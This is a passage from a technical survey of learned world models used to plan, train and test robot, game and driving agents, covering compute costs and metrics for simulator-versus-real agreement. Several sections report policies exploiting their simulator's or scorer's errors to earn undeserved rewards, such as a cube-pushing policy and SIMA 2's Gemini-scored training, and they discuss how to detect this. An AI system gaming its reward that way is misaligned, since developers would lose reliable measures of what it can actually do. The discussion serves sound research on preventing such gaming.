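Zhang and colleagues tested only a handful of plans per decision, probably in part to limit computation. A planner that tests 300 candidate plans of 10 steps each in each of 5 rounds needs 300 × 10 × 5 = 15,000 predictions for one decision. A simulator that generates 24 steps a second, fast enough for a person to play in, would take 625 seconds, or more than ten minutes. Running 300 copies in parallel would cut the wait to about two seconds but would not reduce the total computation.

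The table applies the same calculation to other planners. The last column uses V-JEPA 2's speed of about 2 milliseconds per prediction.

| Planner | Plans per round | Rounds | Steps per plan | Predictions per decision | Time at 24 steps a second | Time at 2 ms a step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, navigation | 3 | 1 | 5 | 15 | 0.6 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
| Alrasheed and colleagues | 100 | 3 | 5 | 1,500 | 1 minute | 3 seconds |
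| The example above | 300 | 5 | 10 | 15,000 | 10 minutes | 30 seconds |
| A standard Push-T planner | 300 | 30 | 6 | 54,000 | 38 minutes | 1.8 minutes |

A good first guess shortens the search. On Push-T, Ziakas and colleagues' method spent 86 seconds planning per episode, compared with 277 for cross-entropy search. Language models can also shorten the search by proposing a few sensible moves, but the planner can then choose only among those moves.

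More search is also wasted if the world model gives bad plans high scores. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined failed plans and had the model score a solution known to work. In 29 of 34 failures on Push-T, one model scored the known solution above everything the search had found, so a better search could have helped. In Meta-World, the model never scored the known solution above what the search had found. There, distance to the goal distinguished successes from failures well when calculated from real outcomes, but no better than chance when calculated from predicted ones.

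Making the search four times as large brought real outcomes closer to the goal only where the search had been the problem. In Meta-World, Jia and colleagues got better results without the world model. They averaged the 30 recorded action sequences that best matched the robot's starting and goal positions, then carried out the result, which solved 127 of 168 tasks. Using the model to choose among recorded sequences solved at most 87.

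### When the images themselves matter

Visual fidelity matters more when a policy is trained or tested inside a video model, because the policy chooses its actions from the generated images. A smeared gripper can lead to a different command, which also changes the next frame. *PiL-World* (2026) makes this argument for testing robot policies, where each frame has to remain usable until the policy's next observation.

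*ProWorld* (2026) compared policies' success rates inside world models with their real success rates. Across 12 combinations of policy and task, the correlation was 0.95 for its own model, 0.67 for the small version of Cosmos 3 and 0.33 for Ctrl-World. Many of the tasks required the models to keep images coherent for more than half a minute. The models differ in more than image quality, so these figures don't isolate its effect.

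Generated frames that look right to a person may still have different encoder features from real frames. Ziakas and colleagues found that the features can differ in overall size, so their method compares only the direction of the feature vectors. When they compared the raw vectors instead, using the same videos, success on Push-T with the fine-tuned generator fell from 82% to 64%.

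## Training experiments: agents that learn inside a learned simulator

An agent can avoid searching before every action by training a policy inside its world model beforehand. Researchers call this learning in imagination. It appeals especially to developers of robots and self-driving cars because a crash inside a model does no physical damage.

### From recordings to a policy

Most versions follow the same steps:

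1. Collect recordings of the environment, including the actions that people or programs took.
2. Train a world model on them.
3. Train a reward predictor, which estimates whether the agent has achieved its task. Usually, also train a first policy to imitate the recorded actions.
4. Starting from a recorded moment, let the policy act inside the world model. The policy picks an action, the model predicts the result, and the reward predictor scores it.
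5. Adjust the policy to make actions that led to more reward more likely, then return to step 4.
6. Test the finished policy in the true environment.

A rising score in steps 4 and 5 is weak evidence of progress, because the policy may be learning to exploit the model's errors. The improvement has to appear in step 6. The policy also has to beat one trained on the same recordings without the simulator, because otherwise the extra data could explain the gain.

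### Dreamer 4: diamonds from recordings alone

Minecraft, a game in which players dig up materials and craft tools from them, is a standard test. Mining a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, which requires iron and a furnace, which require stone tools, and so on, back to collecting a log. Experienced players take about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to get a diamond. An earlier agent, Dreamer 3, learned to find diamonds from 1,400 hours of practice in the game itself.

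In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained their agent, Dreamer 4, without that practice, using only 2,541 hours of play that OpenAI had recorded with paid players.

Its world model has 2 billion parameters and generates 21 frames per second on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre graphics card. The initial design took 64 denoising steps per frame and generated 0.8 frames per second. Most of the speed-up came from cutting this to four steps, after training the network to do in one large step what would otherwise take two smaller ones. Minecraft itself runs at 20 updates per second, so using the model on a single card saves no time compared with playing the real game, but it lets the agent practise without access to the game.

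To check how faithfully Dreamer 4's world model responded to actions, Hafner and colleagues had a person attempt 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The person completed 14, compared with 5 in Oasis, the best earlier model, which tended to add large structures after the player had placed a few blocks. But the memory of Dreamer 4's model covered only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed when they shouldn't have.

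The recordings include a log of events, such as a player mining iron ore. Hafner and colleagues used these events to define 20 tasks with a reward for completing each one. They then froze the world model and trained the policy on imagined rollouts. For each action, the program compares R, the discounted reward that followed, with v, the value it had expected. R includes an estimate of what happens after the rollout ends. The program adjusts the policy to minimise

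0.5 · (average of ln π where R < v) − 0.5 · (average of ln π where R ≥ v) + 0.3 · KL(π, π_imitation),

where π is the probability the policy gives to an action, and KL measures how far its probabilities have moved from those of the imitation policy. In words: make actions that did better than expected more likely and the others less likely, but stay close to how people played.

Dreamer 4's discount factor of 0.997 corresponds to a planning horizon of 333 steps, or 17 seconds of play, which is far too short for a 20-minute task. For the test, people therefore supplied the long-term plan as a fixed list of 25 instructions, from mining ten logs to mining a diamond. Dreamer 4 had learned the necessary skills from recordings.

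The table gives the share of 1,000 games, each an hour long, in which each agent obtained an item. All the agents learned from the same recordings. One of the imitation policies started from Gemma 3, a Google model that handles text and images.

| Item | Imitation from scratch | Imitation, starting from Gemma 3 | Imitation, starting from the world model | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 97.3% | 98.5% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
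| Planks | 95.7% | 98.3% | 99.6% | 98.9% |
| Stick | 95.0% | 97.7% | 98.9% | 98.7% |
| Crafting table | 93.5% | 97.2% | 99.1% | 98.5% |
| Wooden pickaxe | 86.5% | 94.1% | 97.3% | 96.6% |
| Cobblestone | 83.9% | 91.6% | 97.2% | 95.9% |
| Stone pickaxe | 53.8% | 76.7% | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Iron ore | 26.5% | 46.3% | 62.9% | 66.7% |
| Furnace | 16.2% | 42.4% | 51.1% | 58.1% |
| Iron ingot | 4.3% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 39.5% |
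| Iron pickaxe | 0.6% | 11.2% | 16.9% | 29.0% |
| Diamond | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |

The last two columns isolate the effect of imagined practice because they show the same policy before that practice and after it (Dreamer 4). Success rates for the early items hardly changed, but the rate for the iron pickaxe rose from 16.9% to 29.0%, and the average time to get one fell from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes. The iron pickaxe result is stronger evidence than the more famous diamond result, because the agent got diamonds in only seven of 1,000 games.

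The world model also helped before the agent practised inside it. A policy trained by imitation from scratch made an iron pickaxe in 0.6% of games, compared with 16.9% for one that started from the world model. Learning to predict video apparently gave the network features useful for choosing actions. Some of the gain may come from extra data, because the world model learned from all the recordings, while the from-scratch policy learned only from the parts relevant to the tasks. Still, for the iron pickaxe, starting from the world model helped more than practising inside it.

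Hafner and colleagues also tested how many recordings need action labels. They trained models on all the video but supplied the key presses and mouse movements for only some of it. Labels for 100 hours gave 85% of the benefit of full labelling on one measure of image similarity and 100% on another. With 10 hours, the figures were 53% and 75%. This is promising for robotics, where video is plentiful but recorded commands are scarce. However, the test measured predictions over only 16 frames (0.8 seconds), not an agent's success, and the agent that found diamonds had labels for all the recordings.

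### Later Minecraft agents

Hafner described Dreamer 4 as "still far from human-level play", according to InfoQ (2025). A year later, an agent that doesn't practise in imagination surpassed it. Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, describe Mirror, which uses one network to generate video of what an expert would see next and another to infer the action that would produce it. Mirror and Dreamer 4 divide the same problem differently:

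p(next frame | past, task) · p(action | past, next frame) = p(next frame | past, action) · p(action | past, task)

The left side is Mirror's video planner and action network, and the right side is a world model and a policy. Mirror's video planner, which determines how to do the task, can learn from video without action labels. Mirror also starts each plan from the observed frame, so errors in its generated video don't compound.

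Mirror found diamonds nearly eight times as often as Dreamer 4 when both were trained only on labelled recordings, which implies that Mirror succeeded in a little over 5% of games. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method, because Mirror's planner is a 14-billion-parameter version of Cosmos 3 with general video pretraining, while Dreamer 4 learned only from Minecraft. But it shows that an agent can do better than Dreamer 4 on this task without imagined practice.

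Mirror can also learn without action labels or rewards by trying to follow its own video plans in the game. Even a failed attempt shows which action caused which change. Ryu and colleagues report that Mirror obtained an iron pickaxe this way. This version needs trial and error in the game itself, which imagined practice is meant to avoid.

Agents that combine practice in a learned simulator with real play are also improving. *Embodied Graph* (2026) reports that, of the agents it compared, including Dreamer 3, only its own found diamonds within a limited amount of training.

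Language models have gone much further in Minecraft without a learned simulator. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) report that four agents defeated the game's final boss in 27 hours by writing 2,783 programs. The agents had an easier interface, since their programs could read exact positions and call ready-made pathfinding code, neither of which a robot with only a camera has.

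### World-VLA-Loop: learning from near misses

Video models often show a robot succeeding when it should fail. If a gripper closes just beside a cup, the generated video may show it lifting the cup anyway. A policy trained in such a model gets rewards for imprecise movements.

In *World-VLA-Loop*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026) address this by training the world model on near misses as well as successes. They first trained Cosmos-Predict 2 on 35,000 simulated robot recordings, then fine-tuned it for each new task on about 50 successes and 50 near misses. A small network, the reward predictor, uses the video model's internal features to predict whether the robot has completed the task. Training it together with the video model also improved the video. On one real-world task, the generated outcome matched the true one in 90% of tests, compared with 80% without the reward predictor and 54% without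 the near misses.

The policy, OpenVLA-OFT, turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. It practises in groups of eight attempts. If two succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so the update makes the actions in those two attempts more likely and the actions in the other six less likely.

The improved policy then runs on the real robot, and its successes and near misses are added to the training data. For the second round, Liu and colleagues kept only the larger dataset. They fine-tuned the world model again from its simulation-trained version and restarted the policy from its imitation-trained version. The table gives successes in 30 physical trials.

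| Task | Imitation only | After round one | After round two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cup on a plate | 4 | 11 | 15 |
| Push a cube into a dustpan | 8 | 12 | 16 |

The overall gain on the cup task is too large to plausibly be luck, but the second round added only four successes per task, which could be chance. The baseline also had less data. It imitated about 50 successes, while the world model also learned from near misses and later attempts. Imitation can't easily use near misses, but the baseline could have been trained on the new successes.

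A test in LIBERO, a hand-written simulator, indicates how much the world model's errors reduce the agent's success. On six tasks, practice in the learned model raised the average success rate from 83% to 96%. Practice in LIBERO itself reached about 99%, though that figure covers more tasks.

Practice took 25 to 35 hours per task. Image quality got much worse after about 300 frames, so Liu and colleagues left longer tasks for future work.

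### SIMA 2: practising in Genie's worlds

Dreamer 4 and World-VLA-Loop each use a world model fitted to one game or a few tasks. Google DeepMind's SIMA Team has tried a more general one, Genie 3. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes the team's agent, which is built on a small Gemini model and plays 3D games using only the screen, keyboard and mouse. The team had it practise in generated city scenes and tested it in generated natural scenes. Most tasks involved finding something, such as a lollipop in a candy store. Another Gemini model scored videos of the attempts from 0 to 100, and the agent trained on its own scored attempts.

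Scores rose on nearly all the training tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the test tasks. The improvement in natural scenes suggests that the agent learned more than the layout of particular streets.

However, the test also took place inside Genie, and a Gemini model supplied both the training rewards and the final scores. The agent's scores could therefore have risen because it learned to exploit Gemini's scoring mistakes. The team compared the agent only with an earlier version of itself, so the experiment doesn't show whether Genie's worlds are better for training than ordinary games. The range of skills was also narrow because, as Hafner and colleagues note, Genie 3 accepts only camera movements and one general "interact" command.

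The team had better evidence from ASKA, a survival game that the agent hadn't previously trained on. After practising there with the same method, the agent got much further through the game and built a shelter within an hour. Success in ASKA doesn't depend only on Gemini's judgement, but ASKA is an ordinary game rather than a learned simulator. The team also aims to train robots this way, but the paper reports no robot trials.

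### A driving policy on real roads

Comma.ai makes openpilot, software that steers ordinary cars and controls their speed under a driver's supervision. Its announcement of *openpilot 0.11* describes the first version whose driving policy trained entirely in a learned simulator. The research notes *comma.ai openpilot* date the release to 17 March 2026.

The world model has 2 billion parameters and learned from 2.5 million minutes (about 42,000 hours) of driving. It generates 12.2 frames per second on each graphics card. Each second of simulated driving takes 5 frames, so the simulation runs about 2.4 times faster than real time.

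The policy learns by imitation instead of reward. The world model receives one second of video from later in the recorded drive, which shows where the car should end up. When the policy steers the simulated car out of its lane, the world model outputs actions that lead back, and the policy learns to copy them. Ordinary imitation provides few such examples because human drivers rarely drift far.

Comma's earlier simulator, which shifted the viewpoint of recorded images, could handle only small changes in speed. Driving policies trained in it often failed to settle at a sensible speed on the highway. Comma says the new policy is better at settling at a sensible speed, and shows this in simulated tests.

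The evidence from roads is weaker. Users of the test version now choose the mode in which the network controls speed more often than openpilot's standard cruise control. That suggests they like it, but comma's announcement doesn't include crash or driver intervention rates. The new version also changed more than the simulator's images, so usage figures can't isolate the effect of the images. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports fewer collisions after reinforcement learning in a world model, but in simulation.

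### Detecting a policy that exploits its model

In Liu and colleagues' first round, the cube-pushing policy learned to move in front of the cube instead of pushing it properly, because the world model predicted the result incorrectly. Their reward predictor classified 78% of the test recordings for this task correctly, and the initial policy succeeded in 27% of real attempts. If the predictor is equally likely to misclassify successes and failures, 100 attempts produce about 21 deserved rewards and 16 undeserved ones. Such errors mostly slow down learning when they are scattered, but if they favour one kind of movement, training pushes the policy towards it.

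The clearest sign of exploitation is a score that rises inside the model but not outside it, as with Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom player. Finding the cause requires comparing generated and real videos of the same actions. These comparisons have to include failures, because a model that always predicts success would pass a test with only successful recordings. In the cube task, adding the policy's real attempts to the training data corrected the model, and the second policy pushed more precisely.

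Developers can also check a model before training any policy in it. Comma commands a simulated car to move sideways or change speed, then uses a separate network to estimate how far the car moved in the generated video.

*Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) describes another approach, in which agents learn to estimate how reliable their imagined rollouts are. In one simulated running task, the estimated reliability rose as the model's error fell. In a maze, an agent that acted on this estimate reached the goal at step 190, compared with step 362 for the original agent.

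Hafner and colleagues also took steps to prevent these problems in Dreamer 4. They penalized the policy for departing from human play, which kept it near situations in the world model's training data. They trained the policy mainly on successful stretches of the recordings, but trained the world model on an even sample, because a model trained mostly on successes would have made overly optimistic predictions.

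Comma argues that a policy won't cheat as long as it is smaller than its simulator, because a large enough network can keep improving its fidelity with more data and compute. Better fidelity should leave fewer errors to exploit, but a smaller policy can still cheat, as the Doom player did with its far larger world model.

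## Comparisons with the real world: robots and cars tested in learned simulators

Developers also use learned simulators to test finished policies, so they need to know how closely the simulated results match real ones. The most direct check is to start each policy from the same scenes in the simulator and on the real machine, then compare the two sets of success rates. This check measures the same quantity in both settings, whereas WorldArena's correlations related the quality of a model's videos to its usefulness.

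### Correlation, ranking and bias

Write x_i for the real success rate of policy i, y_i for its simulated success rate, and x̄ and ȳ for the averages over all n policies. Three measures then describe different kinds of agreement:

- Correlation is r = Σ(x_i − x̄)(y_i − ȳ) / √(Σ(x_i − x̄)² · Σ(y_i − ȳ)²). It equals 1 when the results lie on a rising straight line and is near 0 when the two rates are unrelated.
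- Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures errors in ranking. For each policy, find the others that the simulator puts on the wrong side of it, and take the largest real gap to any of them (0 if there are none). The MMRV is the average of these gaps.
- Bias is ȳ − x̄, the average amount by which the simulator overstates success.

Suppose a simulator reproduces every real success but shows half of the real failures as successes. Five invented policies would get these results:

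| Policy | Real success rate | Simulated success rate | Overstatement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 60% | 40 |
| B | 40% | 70% | 30 |
| C | 50% | 75% | 25 |
| D | 60% | 80% | 20 |
| E | 80% | 90% | 10 |

The correlation is exactly 1 and the MMRV is 0, but the simulator overstates success by 25 points on average. A developer who only wants the best policy can trust the simulator to pick E. A factory that requires a 90% success rate will also accept E, which will then fail one time in five instead of one in ten.

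Correlation isn't very sensitive to ranking errors either. If the simulator gave C a score of 82%, putting it above D, the correlation would fall only to 0.96. The MMRV would be 0.04, because C and D, whose real scores differ by 10 points, would each add a violation of 0.10 to the average over five policies.

The correlation also depends on which policies are tested. Including half-trained policies that fail at almost everything tends to raise it, because they are easy to tell from good ones. But developers often have to choose between policies that perform similarly. Matching averages can also hide disagreement about individual scenes, for example if a policy succeeds in ten scenes on the real robot and in ten different ones in the simulator.

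### A simulator for tabletop tasks

In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) built small world models for ALOHA, a two-armed robot. Each model predicts compressed images from the robot's commands, and a decoder turns them back into pictures. Both the predictor and the decoder are consistency models, which learn to remove a lot of noise in one large step, so they need only a few steps per frame. As in GameNGen, training adds a little noise to the past frames.

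The simulator runs at 15 frames per second on one gaming graphics card. It stays stable for more than ten minutes in demonstrations, but the measured comparison with real recordings covers 19.2 seconds. Over that time, its average squared pixel error was 0.005, compared with 0.012 for a community version of Dreamer 4 and 0.019 for a fine-tuned Cosmos model.

To check how well the simulator works for testing policies, Wang and colleagues trained four kinds of policy on real data and tested finished and partly trained versions. The tasks were pushing a T-shaped block, threading a rope through clips, putting a mug on a plate and sweeping a pile of small pieces into a tray. Each policy started from the same 20 arrangements in the simulator and on the real robot. Policies earned partial credit, such as one point for grasping the mug and another for placing it.

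The correlation between simulated and real scores was between 0.85 and 0.99, depending on the task. On three of the four tasks, the simulator slightly overstated the scores. These results support using the simulator to discard weak policies, but they don't show that it can tell similar ones apart. With 20 trials, even the real result is uncertain. If a policy succeeds in ten of them, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 27% to 73%.

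The simulator can also produce training data. A person moves a control device and watches the simulated robot respond, with no real mug or plate on the table. Wang and colleagues trained policies on 100 demonstrations recorded this way and compared them with policies trained on 100 real ones. A diffusion policy scored 87.9% with simulated data and 90.3% with real data. ACT, a transformer that outputs short sequences of movements, scored 76.2% with simulated data and 73.6% with real data.

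They describe the two kinds of data as comparable, but their third result fits that description less well. π0.5 scored 73.1% with simulated data and 88.8% with real data. With only ten real trials per task for each mixture of data, luck may explain some of the gap, but π0.5's scores also tended to rise with the share of real data.

Simulated demonstrations still require robot time. For each real task, the simulator was trained on about 600 recordings of a person moving the robot around, which took about six hours to collect, and it replaced only 100 demonstrations. Collecting the recordings is worthwhile only if a team wants many more demonstrations or has many policies to test.

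The tasks were also narrow. Wang and colleagues trained a separate model for each task, used images of only 128 by 128 pixels, and restricted some of the movements. In the pushing task, for example, the arms could move only in a plane. The 20 test arrangements came from the same range as the simulator's training data, so the correlations don't cover new objects or rooms.

### Unfamiliar and hazardous scenes

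Google DeepMind made a more general simulator by fine-tuning Google's Veo 2 video generator on robot recordings (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*). The model takes the current image and the robot's planned positions and generates what four cameras would see. The policy under test uses those images to select its next movements, and the model then generates the images that would follow.

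In the ordinary tests, eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy attempted five tasks, such as putting a snack bar into a lunch bag, both on a real ALOHA robot and in the simulator. The tests used 80 combinations of scene and instruction, with some instructions rephrased, misspelled or written in another language. Each attempt lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether the generated video showed a success. The simulated and real success rates correlated strongly, and the simulator ranked the policies accurately.

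Its simulated success rates were lower than the real ones, the opposite of the bias in Wang and colleagues' simulator. A likely reason is that the model still simulates contact poorly, especially with small objects, and sometimes makes a new object appear while the gripper is handling another. So developers can't apply one correction to all learned simulators and have to measure the bias of each.

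To create unfamiliar scenes, Choromanski and colleagues used an image editor to change the picture from the overhead camera. They added a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an object that the policies had never handled, such as a toy elephant. Another version of Veo then generated matching pictures for the other three cameras. The team also reproduced the edited scenes with real objects and ran the policies on the robot.

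The simulator correctly predicted that soft toys would hurt the best policy's performance least, a new background more, and a new object most. The MMRV was 0.06 and the correlation 0.86. If that correlation comes from only the four kinds of change, it is weak evidence on its own, because four pairs of unrelated numbers would have a correlation at least that high about 7% of the time. The team also compared five policies under each change. The simulated and real results agreed well for backgrounds and soft toys, but all the policies did so badly with new objects that they were hard to tell apart.

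The videos also suggested why the policy failed. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it reached instead for a banana, a more familiar object. A developer can respond by collecting more recordings with unusual objects.

For the hazardous scenes, the DeepMind team generated pairs of a picture and a request. A language model then kept only the pairs that contained a hazard, were ambiguous in some way, and required both the picture and the request to work out what was safe. In one scene, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly while a person's hand was nearby, and the simulated gripper touched the hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. Choromanski and colleagues recreated these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways.

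This is good evidence that the simulator can find real hazards, but the published results are examples rather than a count, so they don't show how many hazards the simulator misses. Measuring that would require real tests of scenes in which the simulated robot behaved safely.

### Predicting success when a task should fail

Robot recordings mostly show successes, so a model can learn that a reach towards an apple ends with the apple in the crate, whatever the fingers do. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) call this optimism bias in *MIRABENCH*. It would produce the pattern in the invented example, where some failures turn into successes and the weakest policies gain the most.

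Their test starts with commands for a successful attempt and changes them so that the attempt should fail. For example, the hand opens while carrying the apple, the grip loses half its strength, or the arm reaches past the object. The model generates one video from the original commands and one from the altered commands. A language model that can read images then compares seven pairs of frames from near the end of the two videos. If most pairs show the object in the same place, the world model has failed to reflect the change.

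The table gives results for nine of the twelve model configurations. Models marked GR1 had extra training on recordings of the GR1 humanoid robot.

| Model (parameters) | Input | Completes the task under normal input | Preserves the failure under altered input |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo (2 billion) | motor commands | 14% | 49% |
| DreamDojo-GR1 (2 billion) | motor commands | 92% | 23% |
| DreamDojo (14 billion) | motor commands | 18% | 13% |
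| DreamDojo-GR1 (14 billion) | motor commands | 92% | 13% |
| Cosmos-GR1 (14 billion) | motor commands | 54% | 15% |
| Wan 2.1 (14 billion) | text | 58% | 87% |
| Wan 2.2 (5 billion) | text | 92% | 56% |
| Happy Horse (not published) | text | 96% | 56% |
| Kling 3.0 Omni (not published) | text | 100% | 36% |

Extra training made the smaller DreamDojo model much better at normal tasks and worse at showing failures. The larger model preserved few failures before or after that training. Yang and colleagues conclude that neither a larger model nor more training on successes reliably fixes the problem. They suggest using recordings of failures as part of the remedy, which fits World-VLA-Loop's finding that near misses made generated outcomes more accurate.

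The failure percentages in the table all correspond to whole numbers out of 39, so small differences mean little. If there were 39 cases, the fall from 49% to 23% would be ten cases, and the difference between 23% and 13% only four.

Comparing text models with models that take motor commands is also unfair. A text model receives a sentence that describes the failure, such as "releases its grip prematurely", while the other models must infer it from the movement of the fingers. A model can also score well without predicting the right failure, because any clear difference between the two videos counts, even if it arises by accident from incoherent video. Yang and colleagues suspect something similar in Wan 2.1, whose videos in a pilot study were often too poor to show a recognisable success.

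The automatic judge agreed with people in 88% of 294 test cases, but it caught only a third of the biased videos from Happy Horse, so Happy Horse's real score is probably lower. The human ratings don't resolve this uncertainty because the paper gives conflicting figures. For Wan 2.1, it reports an optimism bias rate of 50% in one place and 3.4% in another.

The benchmark also assumes that the altered commands would fail on a real robot. This is a safe assumption when the hand opens in mid-air, but a hand with half its normal grip might still hold a light object.

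Separate human ratings show that smooth motion can hide failure. Annotators watched 210 clips from the 14-billion-parameter DreamDojo model and rated the motion good or excellent in 60.4% of them, but rated only 20.9% good or excellent overall. The robot completed its task in 30.5% of the clips. In about two-thirds of the failures, it only jittered in place. Yang and colleagues note that an arm can wiggle smoothly without ever moving towards its target. A video-quality measure that rewards smoothness would give such a clip a good score.

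### Waymo's and Wayve's driving simulators

In February 2026, the driverless taxi company Waymo introduced a world model adapted from Genie 3 (Waymo, 2026). It generates camera images and lidar data, the distance measurements that Waymo's cars make with lasers. The driving software under test takes both as input, so they need to agree. If the image shows a lorry 20 metres ahead and the lidar data puts it at 30, the test does not represent any real situation.

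Engineers control the simulation in three ways. They can change how the car drives, for example to find out whether it could have gone ahead safely where it gave way. They can rearrange the road, the traffic lights and other road users. They can also describe a change in words, such as a different time of day or heavy snow. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded street with floating furniture, a broken-down truck facing the wrong way and an elephant.

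Waymo contrasts this with Gaussian splat reconstructions, which break down when the simulated route moves too far from the recorded one. A generative model can fill in the missing views, but it also has to generate other drivers' reactions to the new route, which aren't in the recording. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam video, but it has to estimate the distances in the scene because a dashcam has no lidar.

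The company calls simulation one of three pillars of its approach to safety and says the rare scenes create a more rigorous safety benchmark. But it gives no figure for how well the model's results agree with real driving, and doesn't say what result would delay a software release. The published examples, such as the elephant, show which scenes the model can generate, but not whether a car that handles a scene in simulation would handle it on a real road.

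Wayve, a British developer of self-driving software, has a similar series of models called GAIA. The *GAIA 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that can generate a scene from nothing, continue a recorded one, or replace selected parts of it. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, the model reproduces the multi-camera arrangement of real cars, and developers can repeat its scenarios.

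James (2025) reports that Wayve designed the next version, GAIA-3, specifically to evaluate driving software. EVMagz reports that early internal tests found closer agreement with real driving, but gives no measure of it. Wayve is working with the University of Warwick on DriveSafeSim, a government-funded project to find out whether models like GAIA-3 can support formal safety evaluation. Until such work produces results, GAIA-3 is useful for finding faults, but good performance in it can't serve as proof that a car is safe.

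### From ordinary driving to rare dangers

Companies want these simulators mainly for events that are too rare or dangerous to test on the road. Autonomous Vehicle International reports one crash per 535,000 miles in the United States, with 0.064% of crashes involving a tree, or about one tree collision per 840 million miles. Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a driver by February 2026. At the average US rate, the chance of at least one tree collision in that distance is about 21%, so there are almost no real collisions to compare the simulated ones with.

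Agreement on ordinary trips can't fill this gap, because rare events hardly affect the averages. Suppose that on one trip in 10,000 a child runs out from behind a parked van. One driving policy stops in time in 90% of these cases and another in 10%, but they are otherwise equally good. Their overall success rates differ by only 0.008 percentage points. A simulator that ranked the two policies in the wrong order would have an MMRV of 0.00008, close to the perfect score of 0.

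Errors may also be larger in rare cases, because a simulator has few recordings of them to learn from, and errors in the controlled experiments were much larger outside the training range. Pretraining on varied video can widen that range, which is why Waymo started from Genie 3. But internet video of a tornado doesn't include the lidar data a car would record near one, or show how well the car's tyres would grip. Optimism bias could add to these errors if a model has seen thousands of near misses and hardly any collisions.

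Developers can still check rare cases more directly. They can keep recordings of real crashes and near misses out of the training data, start the simulator a few seconds before each event with the same driving commands, and count how often it produces the same outcome. They can also rebuild some simulated hazards with props, as DeepMind did with the laptop and scissors, or on a test track. The sample has to include scenes in which the simulator predicted no harm, because it could have missed a danger in them.

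Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty about failure rates. A car that handles a staged hazard 30 times without a failure could still have a true failure rate of about 10%. Showing with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 encounters would take about 3,000 trials without a failure.

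## Estimates of the data and compute a general agent would need

Learning a skill by trial and error can take billions of steps. A general agent, one that can handle many kinds of task without separate training for each, would need practice in far more situations than any robot has encountered. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much data and compute that would take, but published prices, datasets and training runs give a rough idea of which costs are large and when a learned simulator would lower them.

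### Four separate costs

Developers who use a learned simulator pay for four things:

- training the simulator, once per version;
- running it, which costs more the longer an agent practises;
- planning with it, which costs more the more decisions the finished agent makes and the more plans it compares each time;
- gathering real data to correct it, which takes robots, places and people's time.

The first three can be priced by the number of hours they would take on an H100, the GPU that ran Dreamer 4. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) gives a median on-demand price of $3.92 an hour for November.

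An H100 can do at most about 10^15 operations per second, and a well-run training job might achieve 40% of that, or 1.4 × 10^18 FLOPs an hour. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the largest of Nvidia's first Cosmos models took 3 × 10^24 FLOPs, which is about 2.1 million H100-hours, or $8 million. The investment firm Bessemer Venture Partners reports that Cosmos used 10,000 H100s for three months, which would cost about $86 million. Nvidia probably also used the cluster to train the smaller models, run experiments and process video, so the largest model's final training run may account for only a tenth of the total cost.

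Planning becomes expensive when an agent has to make many decisions. The 15,000 predictions per decision in the earlier example take 625 seconds at 24 steps a second and cost 68 cents on an H100. A task with 1,000 decisions would cost $680, or about $33 with a latent model that takes 2 milliseconds per prediction.

### The price of a billion steps

At 24 steps a second, a billion steps take 11,574 hours. The table lists their cost on several systems, assuming one card runs one copy of the simulator.

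| Simulator | Steps per second | Card and hourly price | Card-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, at 24 fps | 24 | H100, $3.92 | 11,574 | $45,400 |
| Dreamer 4's world model | 21 | H100, $3.92 | 13,228 | $51,900 |
| ABot-World-0 | 16 | RTX 5090, $0.72 | 17,361 | $12,500 |
| Hand-written | 100,000 | H100, $3.92 | 2.8 | $11 |

Cheaper rental lowers these figures somewhat. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives $2.82 an hour for an H100, which would reduce the first row to $32,600. The index fell from $6.62 in late 2023 to $2.79 in July 2025 but has barely moved since, so developers can't count on rental prices to keep falling.

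*ABot-World-0* (2026) describes a world model that runs at 720p on a single gaming card. Its low price depends on running at its top speed of 16 frames per second. The model takes 1.2 seconds to show the first frame after a new action, so an agent that waits to see each result would complete fewer steps. Rubloff's *Odyssey Unveils Interactive Video* reports that an earlier commercial system cost $1 to $2 per user-hour to run. At that rate, 11,574 hours would cost about $12,000 to $23,000.

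The amount of experience in a step also varies. Comma's driving simulator uses only five frames per second of driving, so a billion of its steps cover about 55,600 hours.

The hand-written simulator needs roughly 4,000 times less compute per step. Stanford's *Simulating Virtual Worlds for Training* (2024), a set of lecture slides, explains how simulators reach such speeds. Developers used to run many separate copies of a game engine. Each held its own copy of the same building and had too little work to fill a graphics card. A batch simulator keeps the objects from all the worlds in shared tables, and the card updates many rows at once. One such system, Madrona, advanced 16,000 games of hide-and-seek by one step in 7.9 milliseconds, or about 2 million steps a second.

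These worlds are simple, but an agent can still learn from them. In another system, an agent practised navigating scanned homes for 2.5 billion frames in 48 hours, including policy training, on one gaming graphics card. A learned simulator therefore makes economic sense mainly for things that engineers can't easily write down, such as how dough folds or how a pedestrian reacts to a car.

### How much data recent models used

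Plain video shows what happens, while video with recorded actions also links each change to a command, so the table separates the two. The last two rows are datasets for training policies rather than world models.

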